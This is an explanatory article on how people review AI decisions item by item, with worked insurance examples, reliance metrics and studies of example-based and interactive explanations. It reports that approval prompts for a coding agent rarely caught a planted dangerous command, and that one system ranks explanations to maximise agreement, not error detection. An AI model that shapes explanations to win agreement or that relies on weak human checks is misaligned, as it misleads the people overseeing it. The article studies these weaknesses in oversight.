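# Item-by-item human review of AI decisions through an interactive interface

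## What is item-by-item review of an AI decision?

Item-by-item review is a way for a person, called the reviewer, to check an AI system's decision. The reviewer asks the system for its reasons, looks at the supporting data one piece at a time, asks for more or stops, and then accepts, changes or rejects the decision. A case is the matter the system has decided, such as an insurance claim or a medical image. A supporting item is a piece of data offered in support of the decision, such as a similar past case or a source document.

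In human-computer interaction research, *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "explanation user interface" for any output of an explainable AI system that a user can directly interact with. Item-by-item review is narrower because the items appear one at a time, the reviewer decides whether to see another, and the exchange ends in a verdict.

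It is unclear whether item-by-item review helps reviewers catch wrong decisions or mainly makes them more confident in whatever the system decided. A reviewer who accepts a wrong decision after reading three convincing items has done more work than one who clicked "approve" immediately, but the person affected by the decision is no better off.

### The review loop

The steps run in this order:

1. A case arrives.
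2. The system decides it.
3. The reviewer asks why.
4. One supporting item appears, usually with a short stated reason.
5. The reviewer asks for another item, as often as she likes, or stops.
6. She accepts, changes or rejects the decision.
7. If she wants to, she sends a correction back to the system or to the people who maintain it.

In an invented case, a man reports that somebody broke into his parked car and took a camera, a laptop and some jewellery, worth £4,800 in total. He has no receipts. The insurer's system flags the claim as fraudulent. The reviewer, a claims handler, asks why, and the screen displays a one-line reason saying that the policyholder raised his cover nine days before the theft. Below the reason, the screen shows one similar past claim. That customer had also claimed for goods stolen from a car, had no receipts, and had raised her cover twelve days beforehand. Investigators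 later found the goods in her flat.

The reviewer could stop there, and probably would if she were busy, but she asks for another past claim. This second one also involves a theft from a car soon after a rise in cover, but the insurer paid it because the policyholder had raised the cover at the annual renewal, as the insurer's own letter recommended. She checks the present claim and finds that its rise also came at renewal. A third past claim, a proven fraud, involves a rise in the middle of the policy year. She now suspects that the system treats all recent rises alike, when only mid-year rises are useful evidence of fraud. She rejects the flag and sends back a note that rises at renewal should not count.

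The outcome depended on which item the software picked second. If it had picked another proven fraud, she would have accepted a wrong decision, and with more confidence than she had after the first item.

Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, describe a working version of the loop, which they call Ardent, and give a simple model of how a run of items moves a person's belief. In Ardent the person first states the action she intends to take. (This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think for themselves.) Then she sees the system's proposal, and explanations follow in ranked order for as long as she keeps asking. Write $b_t(a)$ for her belief, before the $t$-th explanation $e_t$, that $a$ is the right answer, and $q(e_t,a)$ for how likely she thinks that explanation would be if $a$ were right.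 Then, leaving out a factor that cancels,

$$b_{t+1}(a) \propto b_t(a)\, q(e_t,a).$$

Suppose the claims handler starts at even odds and thinks the first past claim is three times as likely to turn up if the present claim is fraudulent as if it is legitimate. Her estimated probability of fraud rises to 75%. A second item of the same strength raises it to 90%, while equally strong evidence against fraud returns it to 50%. This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the system is right. It also counts each item as independent evidence, which gives them too much weight if the software chose both because they resemble each other.

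Ardent learns from past exchanges which explanations to show first, and its objective is to maximise how often people take the action the system proposed. Explanations may often expose nonsensical predictions as well as justify sound ones, as Chan and colleagues expect, but because this objective counts agreement, it does not reward explanations that help people catch errors.

### A bare button and a fixed explanation

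The simplest alternative is a button to approve or reject the decision, with no reasons or supporting items. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works roughly this way in its manual mode, where it shows each command before running it and waits for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

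Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the button with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own code may do better. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the setting, which stayed the same throughout.

The other common design is a fixed explanation, which appears whole beside the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, reports that most systems offer this design, although users also want further information on request. Showing everything at once can have drawbacks. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built a tool that rates the mood of whatever a person types. One version had a single gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by its contribution.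 The 100 users in their first study expected the word-by-word version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using both. Their comments suggested that the detail distracted them and upset their rough idea of how the tool worked.

Springer and Whittaker therefore recommend starting simple and disclosing detail in stages, which is close to item-by-item review. But they suggest that a simple first view helps partly because it hides the system's possible errors. That may help users of a mood gauge, but it is a defect for a reviewer whose job is to find errors, and anyone who adapts the idea for review has to address it.

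Showing items only when the reviewer asks also has a drawback, because a claims handler who is satisfied with the first item never sees the second. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a workplace chatbot with a visual map of the information behind its answers. The design team debated opening the map only on request but decided to display it by default, partly because users often fail to recognise that an answer needs verifying. The paper acknowledges that newcomers might find this overwhelming.

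### Checking one decision and validating a system

The same screen can be used for two kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or overrides single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which a person watches how the system behaves over many cases and redesigns or retrains it. Its examples are a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report for one patient and a designer who monitors a model for drift, the gradual loss of performance over time.

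In the insurance example, the first job is to decide whether this man gets his £4,800. The second is to find out whether the system wrongly flags everyone who raises their cover at renewal. The reviewer's three items were enough for the first job but only gave her a suspicion about the second. Reviewers can easily confuse the two without noticing. A reviewer who finds ten flags in a row well supported has learned little about the claims that the system let through.

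A system can get every reviewed case right and still have the wrong rule, a problem as old as the method. *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques* (Dix, 1992) proposed a database tool called Query-by-Browsing, in which the user ticks some records and crosses out others until the system infers a rule and highlights every record that fits it. In Dix's example, all the well-paid employees on the screen work in accounts, so the highlighted rows look right whether the rule is "well paid" or "well paid and in accounts". Dix proposed displaying the inferred rule beside the records, which he thought would be difficult if not impossible with a neural network. Dix and Patrick built the first prototype, described in *Query by Browsing* (1994). Its users could answer "yes", "no" or "yes but", or keep marking records. Dix and Patrick wanted both the rule and the records on the screen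 because each helps with a different difficulty. People recognise a rule more easily than they write one, but they have trouble with negations and logical connectives, and looking at a few key records can make the rule's meaning clear. The tool still exists, and since 2025 its users can also mark which columns or single cells matter (Dix, 2025, *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations*). *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to respond that the output is right but for the wrong reason, which a plain verdict leaves out.

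### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose, inventing again, that the insurer eventually learns the truth about 1,000 claims. The system decided 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly, and the reviewers' verdicts fell out like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System right (900) | 780: appropriate reliance | 120: underreliance |
| System wrong (100) | 50: overreliance | 50: appropriate reliance |

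Overreliance is accepting a wrong decision from the system, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right decisions and rejecting wrong ones, so it covers two cells. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong, here 50 out of 100. Since a claim is either fraudulent or genuine, rejecting a wrong decision produces the right one. The reviewers' overall accuracy is therefore the share of claims in the two appropriate-reliance cells, which is 830 out of 1,000, or 83%.

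Now the insurer adds similar past claims to the screen, and these persuade reviewers to accept more of the AI's decisions. Reviewers accept 870 of the 900 right decisions and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 90%, while the detection rate falls from 50% to 30%. A manager who watches only accuracy will call the new screen a success, even though a reviewer who accepted all 1,000 decisions unread would also have scored 90%.

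The general relation is short. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that the system gets right, $u$ the share of those that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and $d$ the detection rate. Accuracy is then

$$A = p(1-u) + (1-p)\,d.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a nine-point drop in detection lowers accuracy by the same amount as a one-point rise in underreliance. The better the system, the less its remaining errors affect overall accuracy, even though the reviewer's job is to catch them.

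Real data show the same pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. The paper mainly examines an alternative procedure, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks ties, but its figures also allow a comparison of people with and without AI advice. Subtracting those figures shows that advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, advice raised overall accuracy by roughly three points.

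*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found limited benefit from showing people the AI's two best candidate answers on questions where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions. When a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one does not identify the right one, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

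Many experiments still report accuracy first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. The four cells of the table don't show whether a reviewer who accepts a correct decision already held the same opinion. That is why 20 of the 22 studies recorded people's own judgement before showing them the AI's. Experimenters can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to a correct AI answer, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the first group switched 34% of the time and the second kept their answer 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, people were therefore more likely to reject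 correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but then adding an explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy further.

An interface can also change which mistakes people make while their accuracy stays put. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, or with none. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells the two situations apart from how much evidence she demands before saying yes. If $H$ is the share of present themes that she accepts, $F$ the share of absent themes that she accepts, and $Z$ the function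 that converts a share into a score on the normal curve, the two quantities are

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

A lower $c$ means she says yes on less evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but an AI recommendation lowered $c$ by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The participants were lay people who each solved 20 word puzzles, so the effect sizes may not carry over to claims handlers. One comparison bears directly on item-by-item review. People who received a recommendation and could then explore other interpretations still had a threshold 0.21 lower than people without AI, whereas those who explored the evidence with no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. They also took longer, 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for people who had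 only the recommendation.

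## What can the system show as supporting data?

The claims handler saw similar past claims, but her software could also have shown her the training examples that most influenced the decision, a typical case of proven fraud, or the renewal letter itself. These look much the same on a screen, but they come from different calculations, and some may have played no part in the decision.

### Similar past cases

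A neural network turns each case it processes into lists of numbers, one per layer, called internal representations. Cases that the network treats alike end up with similar lists. To find similar past cases, software runs each past case through the network and stores the list from one layer. It then computes the new case's list from the same layer, measures its distance to every stored list, and returns the $k$ closest cases, called the $k$ nearest neighbours.

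Suppose, inventing again, that the network describes each claim by only two numbers, and that the present claim sits at (3.0, 1.0). Its five nearest neighbours are these:

| Past claim | Position | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.3, 1.4) | 0.50 | legitimate |
| B | (3.6, 0.2) | 1.00 | fraud |
| C | (2.25, 2.0) | 1.25 | fraud |
| D | (1.8, −0.6) | 2.00 | legitimate |
| E | (4.5, 3.0) | 2.50 | fraud |

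The distance to claim A is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. If all five votes count equally, fraud wins three to two. If each vote is weighted by one divided by the claim's distance, fraud gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 and legitimate gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so legitimate wins.

With equal votes, the system flags the claim as fraud, even though the nearest past claim, claim A, is legitimate. For such mismatches, *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) suggests that it may be more intuitive to show the nearest neighbours whose majority matches the decision. If the screen has room for only one, the claims handler would then see claim B. The explanation would be tidier, but she would be less likely to catch a wrong flag, because claim A is the item most likely to make her doubt it.

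The distances also depend on what the network has learned. If it treats all recent rises in cover alike, it will place a claim with a rise at renewal close to proven frauds with mid-year rises, and the neighbours will seem to confirm the mistake.

### Training examples that influenced the decision

Training-data attribution is the general name for methods that trace a model's output to examples in its training data. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. Delete one training example $z$, retrain the model without it, and see how much worse the model does on the present case $z'$:

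$$\tau(z,z') = \mathcal{L}(z',\theta_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(z',\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of the model trained on all the data, and $\theta_{-z}$ for those of the model trained without $z$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output moves away from the answer attached to the case. A reviewer doesn't know the right answer yet, so the software can attach the system's own decision instead. Then $\tau$ measures how much support that decision would lose if $z$ had not been in the training data.

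Retraining a large model once for every example would cost far too much. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without any retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta^*).$$

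The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise the loss on $z$ fastest. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. The Hessian, $H$, is the average of the second derivatives of the loss over all $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying the gradient for $z$ by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, gives how far the parameters would move if $z$ were left out of training.

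In words, $\mathcal{I}(z,z')$ divided by $n$ estimates how much the loss on the present case would rise if the developers removed $z$ and retrained. A large positive score means that $z$ supported the decision, and a negative one means that $z$ pulled against it. (Koh and Liang's own formula has the opposite sign, because it describes giving an example more weight.)

A simple example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose an insurer predicts the value of a stolen bicycle by averaging four past claims of 2, 3, 4 and 7, in hundreds of pounds. The only parameter is the average, $\theta^* = 4$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - z$ and $H$ is 1. The present bicycle is worth 6. For the past claim of 7, the score is $(4-6)(4-7) = 6$, so the formula predicts that removing it would raise the loss by 6/4 = 1.5. If the insurer removes it, the average drops to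 3 and the loss rises from 2 to 4.5, an increase of 2.5. The formula correctly predicts an increase but underestimates it, because it treats the removal as a tiny change when the claim is a quarter of the data.

A large network has millions of examples, so that error shrinks, but there are others. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train networks that far. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the standard mathematical fixes move the score away from the effect of removing an example. Even that effect is unstable, because retraining involves chance and two runs can give different results. Inverting $H$ is also impractical for a large language model, so everyone who uses influence functions at that scale approximates the formula, which is itself an approximation.

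### Prototypes and retrieved documents

A prototype is an example that stands for a whole class, such as a typical proven fraud. Su and colleagues compute simple prototypes by grouping the training examples into a few clusters according to the network's internal representation. Each cluster takes the label that most of its members have, and a new case takes the label of the nearest cluster centre. The centre is an average of lists of numbers, so the software has to show reviewers real training examples near it instead. Other systems learn their prototypes while the network trains, so they require retraining the whole network.

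Two or three clusters are enough for good decisions. In tests with three language models on two tasks (spotting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another), replacing the model's last step with clusters lowered accuracy by at most 2.8%. But the clusters do not change from one case to the next. A claims handler would see the same few typical frauds with each flag and learn little about why the system flagged this man.

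Retrieved documents are closer to what a claims handler already uses, such as the policy wording, the letters and the police report. A common way to find them is BM25, a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other systems find documents by comparing internal representations, the same method used to find past cases.

It matters whether a system searches for supporting documents before or after it writes its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches first and adds the documents to its input, so they can affect the answer. Other tools search afterwards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "double-check response" feature in Google's Gemini app, which highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar results from Google Search. These results may be good evidence that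 the answer is true, but the search that found them cannot explain why Gemini gave it.

### Whether the items produced the decision

Faithfulness is the degree to which a supporting item actually produced the decision. A similar case may not be faithful at all, because an ordinary network applies its learned weights to the new case without looking anything up. If the insurer settled claim A after the network finished training, claim A cannot have contributed to the decision, however similar it is.

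Su and colleagues avoid this problem by changing how the system decides. They train a neural network as usual, take the internal representation from just before its final step, and pass it to a simple classifier whose reasoning is easy to follow, such as a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree or the clusters described above. They call this a wrapper box. In the nearest-neighbour version, the neighbours' votes determine the decision. Across the three models and two tasks, this version changed accuracy by less than 1% in either direction.

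The explanation describes the wrapper, not the original network, and the two can disagree about a case. It is also complete only if the reviewer sees every example that voted. If fifty past claims vote and the screen shows three, the reviewer sees only part of what determined the decision. Counting only three votes would make a three-claim explanation complete, but would probably reduce accuracy. Item-by-item review always has this problem, because most reviewers will stop long before the fiftieth item.

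A direct test of whether an item mattered is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. Removing claim B from the invented example with equal votes brings the sixth-nearest claim into the vote. If that claim is legitimate, the vote becomes three to two for legitimate and the flag disappears, but if it is another fraud, the vote and the flag stay the same. Whether claim B was decisive therefore depends on a claim that was not on the screen.

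Su and colleagues ran this test at scale. Their procedure takes the training examples that carry the same label as the decision, ranks them by closeness, removes them in batches until the decision flips, and then tries to shrink the removed set. With the nearest-neighbour wrapper, it found a set that flipped the decision for every test case. The size of the sets is more informative than this success rate, because removing every example with the predicted label is bound to change the vote eventually. The median was 211 examples for toxic language and about 78 for the sentence task. With clusters, the median for toxic language was 6,377 out of roughly 6,900 training examples.

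An older method that picks the set with influence functions did badly. On the sentence task it proposed a set for about 90% of cases, but removing that set changed the decision in only 0.39% of them. Su and colleagues think the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method's designers built it for two possible answers and this task had three.

A median of 211 means there is usually no single past case behind a decision. The test also left part of the system unchanged, because Su and colleagues removed examples from the vote but kept the network's internal representation, which had been learned from all of them.

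The same test takes little compute for retrieved documents because it requires no retraining. An insurer can delete the renewal letter from the system's input and run the claim again.

### Clinicians and the heartbeat classifier

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface that let clinicians look through neighbours themselves. The underlying network classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal, supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic, or fusion beats. It classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but only about 70% of the supraventricular and fusion beats, which are rare in the training data.

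For each beat, the interface found the 50 nearest neighbours among about 81,000 training beats and predicted their majority class. A bar chart showed the number of neighbours in each class. A row of dots represented the neighbours in order of similarity, and the clinician could select any run of dots to see those beats overlaid. She could also use an editing tool to stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat and watch the neighbours change.

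Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three versions, each with 12 beats, 4 of which the system got wrong. They used the first two versions in random order. One showed neighbours, and the other, included for comparison, gave a probability and highlighted the parts of the beat that mattered most to the prediction. The third version showed neighbours and added the editor.

| Share of predictions that participants agreed with | Highlighted parts | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
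|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Prediction wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, the clinicians agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 initially leaned towards the correct class, then persuaded themselves otherwise after seeing the system's answer. Showing neighbours cut agreement with wrong predictions by 25 percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones. This is encouraging because a reviewer's interface should have that effect, but the result comes from 14 people judging four wrong beats per version. Participants also often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the wrong prediction, which is weaker than detecting an error.

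Participants' comments suggest that neighbours helped because they let participants compare beats in clinical terms. For example, participants could see that the normal neighbours had a P-wave (a small bump before the main spike) and the current beat did not. One participant used this difference to overrule a wrong prediction of "normal". Participants also found that some nearly identical beats had different labels, a flaw that arose because the labellers had seen the beats before and after each one, while the network had not. Several participants asked how the labelling had been done.

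When the neighbours looked wrong, no participant guessed that the network had been trained on too few beats of that kind. Participants seldom opened the editor when the neighbours agreed with each other, so they probably would not have tested a mistake that all the neighbours shared.

The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, and at least once it may have raised confidence for a poor reason. One physician, who believed that narrowness is one sign of a ventricular beat, stretched a narrow beat, saw the neighbours shift towards normal, and became more confident in the "ventricular" prediction. But another participant said that the main spike of a ventricular beat should be broad. The first physician had learned that the system behaved as she expected, but not whether her expectation was right.

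### What model developers want

Nguyen and colleagues asked practitioners what they would want from training-data attribution. They first interviewed ten people, mostly in health care, human resources and engineering, none of whom had heard of the technique. Those who only used AI systems had little interest in the training data or no time for it, whereas developers said bad data caused most of their bugs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore surveyed 31 developers.

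Each developer saw a mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring model, and adjusted a mock debugging tool until it showed the information they found most useful. They could view one to ten training examples. In about 64% of the trials they chose ten, the maximum, so some may have wanted more. Nobody chose one or two. They said that seeing several examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them test their own hunch about its cause, although some also wanted to keep the number manageable.

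The developers disagreed about what should make an example relevant. Some wanted the examples whose removal would change the outcome most. Others wanted those that would have the largest effect if they were given more weight in training or a different label. None chose the standard setting in the research literature, which is the effect on the loss of removing a single example.

Developers looking for a fault in a whole system have a different job from a claims handler who has one claim to review and more waiting. But if developers need about ten examples to understand one error, a reviewer who stops after the first example probably has too little information. Which examples to show first and whether examples make reviewers more accurate are separate questions.

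### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

The training data for a large language model can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). To find supporting data in it, researchers have mainly either estimated how much training examples influenced an output or searched for matching text.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check influence estimates. One tests whether they predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, and the other tests whether they rank known supporting examples first. Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with ranking. They trained one small model on a body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that had a certain property, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. A good method should rank the removed sentences near the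 top for those questions.

How well this worked depended on what the model had learned. For one grammatical pattern, in sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the property. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the best figure was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both halves. Sindlinger and colleagues count many of the others as indirectly relevant. That may be fair as an account of how the model learned, but these sentences don't help a reviewer check whether the fact is true.

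When the researchers retrained the models without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, and without many that mentioned only one half, the share of facts the models got right fell by less than four percentage points, from 18.8% to 15.1% in one case. Most of the facts the models got right did not depend on the sentences that stated them. These were small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

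Searching for matching text is much easier to scale. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. The tool works on a finished answer in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long and contain rare words.
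3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 and colour them by relevance.

The first step is fast because the software has sorted the training text in advance and can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens through 4.6 trillion tokens of that text took 4.5 seconds on average.

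OLMoTrace can find likely causes of a model's errors in its training data. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes an OLMo model that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found examples containing the later date in the data from the last stage of training, and Ai2 removed such dates before training a larger model.

Many matches are less useful. When Liu and colleagues had another language model grade the results, it rated only 55% of the top five documents as relevant. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a newer OLMo model for a short biography of himself. The model got his employer wrong and falsely credited him with founding a company. OLMoTrace returned documents about other people that happened to contain phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

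Small changes of wording can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

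So a match shows that the phrase was in the training data, and little else. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or evidence for it. A reviewer can still use a match as a lead. If the answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, she can open the matching document, see who published it, and judge whether to believe it. A missing match doesn't mean the model made something up, since it may have paraphrased.

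She should be especially careful with long highlights. Ai2 explains that the tool merges overlapping matches from different documents, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full in any one of them. A whole sentence can therefore be highlighted even though no document contains its claim. Adjacent matches carry the same risk. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, one match in a biography of Celine Dion ends at "when she won the 1988" and another begins at "Eurovision Song Contest". The combination is true here, but two such matches would look the same if she had won a different prize in 1988.

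All of this requires access to the training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) limited its experiments mainly to the OLMo and Llama families because researchers cannot get the training data of GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. A reviewer checking output from one of those models can look at retrieved documents or at past cases from her own organisation's files, but she cannot trace a sentence back to the training data.

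## How can a reviewer ask the system for its reasons?

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning it applied rules collected from human specialists. One of its several hundred rules was that if an organism is gram-positive and round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that it is a streptococcus.

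MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion it was testing and asked the doctor for the facts its rules required. When it asked how the organism grew, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already confirmed. If the doctor typed WHY again, the program showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. The doctor could also type HOW and name a conclusion, and the program listed the rules that had led to it.

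These answers were faithful because the program printed the steps it had followed. If the insurer's system worked this way, the claims handler could type HOW and read the rule that a rise in cover shortly before a loss, together with missing receipts, is strong evidence of fraud. She would see immediately that the rule has no exception for rises at renewal. In the opening example, she had to look at three past claims before she suspected this.

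A faithful answer can still leave out what the reviewer needs. William Clancey, who studied MYCIN's rules to teach from them, pointed out that the rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight didn't include the medical reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Without that reason, a doctor might not know when to break the rule.

A neural network has no list of rules for a reviewer to read, so software usually computes an explanation after the decision, often by changing the input and observing how the output changes. This adds a second source of error, because the explanation can misdescribe how the network reached its decision even when its decision about the claim is correct.

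### Five questions and their computations

*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents an interface that answers "why", "why not", "what if" and "how certain" questions separately. A reviewer also needs to know what is missing from the file, but the paper does not list that as a question type.

Suppose the insurer's system gives each claim a fraud score and flags anything above 50%. An ordinary claim scores 10%. The score is 40% if the claim's only unusual feature is a recent rise in cover, 20% if it is missing receipts, and 80% if the claim has both, as the present one does.

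| Question | What the software computes | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you flag it? | How much each fact contributed to the score | Recent rise: 45 points. Missing receipts: 25 points |
| Why not pay it? | A small change that would reverse the decision | Without the rise, the score would be 20% |
| What if the rise had come mid-year instead of at renewal? | The score of the edited claim | Still 80% |
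| How sure are you? | The system's estimated probability | 80% |
| What is missing? | How far each absent document could move the score | Receipts: down to 40%. Police report: down to 75% at most |

The "why" row uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie a popular explanation method called SHAP. The difficulty is that the two facts together add more than the sum of what they add separately. If the software adds the rise first, the score goes up by 30 points, and if it adds the rise after the missing receipts, by 60. The average is 45. The same calculation gives the receipts 25, and the two contributions account for the whole increase from 10% to 80%. For any number of facts, the contribution of fact $i$ is

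$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all the facts, $S$ is a group of facts already added, and $v(S)$ is the score with only that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. A real system has too many facts to try every order, so SHAP usually estimates the result. It also fills in the facts not yet added with values from other claims, which can produce combinations that no real customer would have.

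A "why not" answer is called a counterfactual explanation. The software searches for the smallest change to the case that would reverse the decision. The designers choose how to measure the size of a change, and several changes may work equally well. In this case, receipts would also have reversed the flag.

The answer to "how sure" is useful only if the system is well calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 claims scored at 80% are fraudulent. The reviewer can't check this from a single claim. MYCIN handled "what is missing" by prompting the user for the facts it lacked and explaining on request why it needed them.

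The "why" answer in the table is accurate, since the rise did contribute most to the score. But a recent rise looks suspicious, so the answer would probably make the claims handler more confident in a wrong flag. Only the "what if" answer shows that the system treats a rise at renewal like any other. To get that answer, she has to think of the edit herself, and the system must have a field for the date or reason of the rise.

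### Changing the case to see what happens

The heartbeat editor described earlier let clinicians make such changes, with little benefit. A much larger experiment from the same year, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), had a similar result. It compared fixed explanations with editable ones on three tasks. In two tasks, participants used seven facts about a defendant to make a prediction. One task asked whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other asked whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

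The experiment also included unfamiliar cases, which were unlike the training data. For the defendant tasks, the researchers trained the AI only on people aged at least 25 or 26, then tested it on younger people as well. For the biographies, they trained it on longer texts and added shorter ones to the test. The AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases dropped by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies.

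Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six conditions. They had a short training phase, then a test of 20 decisions, half of them on unfamiliar cases. One group never had AI help. The other five had either fixed or editable explanations during training, then the same kind of help, a simpler kind or none during the test. The fixed version gave the AI's prediction and coloured the facts or words that influenced it. The editable version also let participants change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

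Editable explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over fixed ones in any task, for familiar or unfamiliar cases, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pre-trial task, participants who could edit throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than those with the fixed version. Participants in both defendant tasks were still more likely to call the AI's help useful if they could edit, but the difference was not significant in the biography task.

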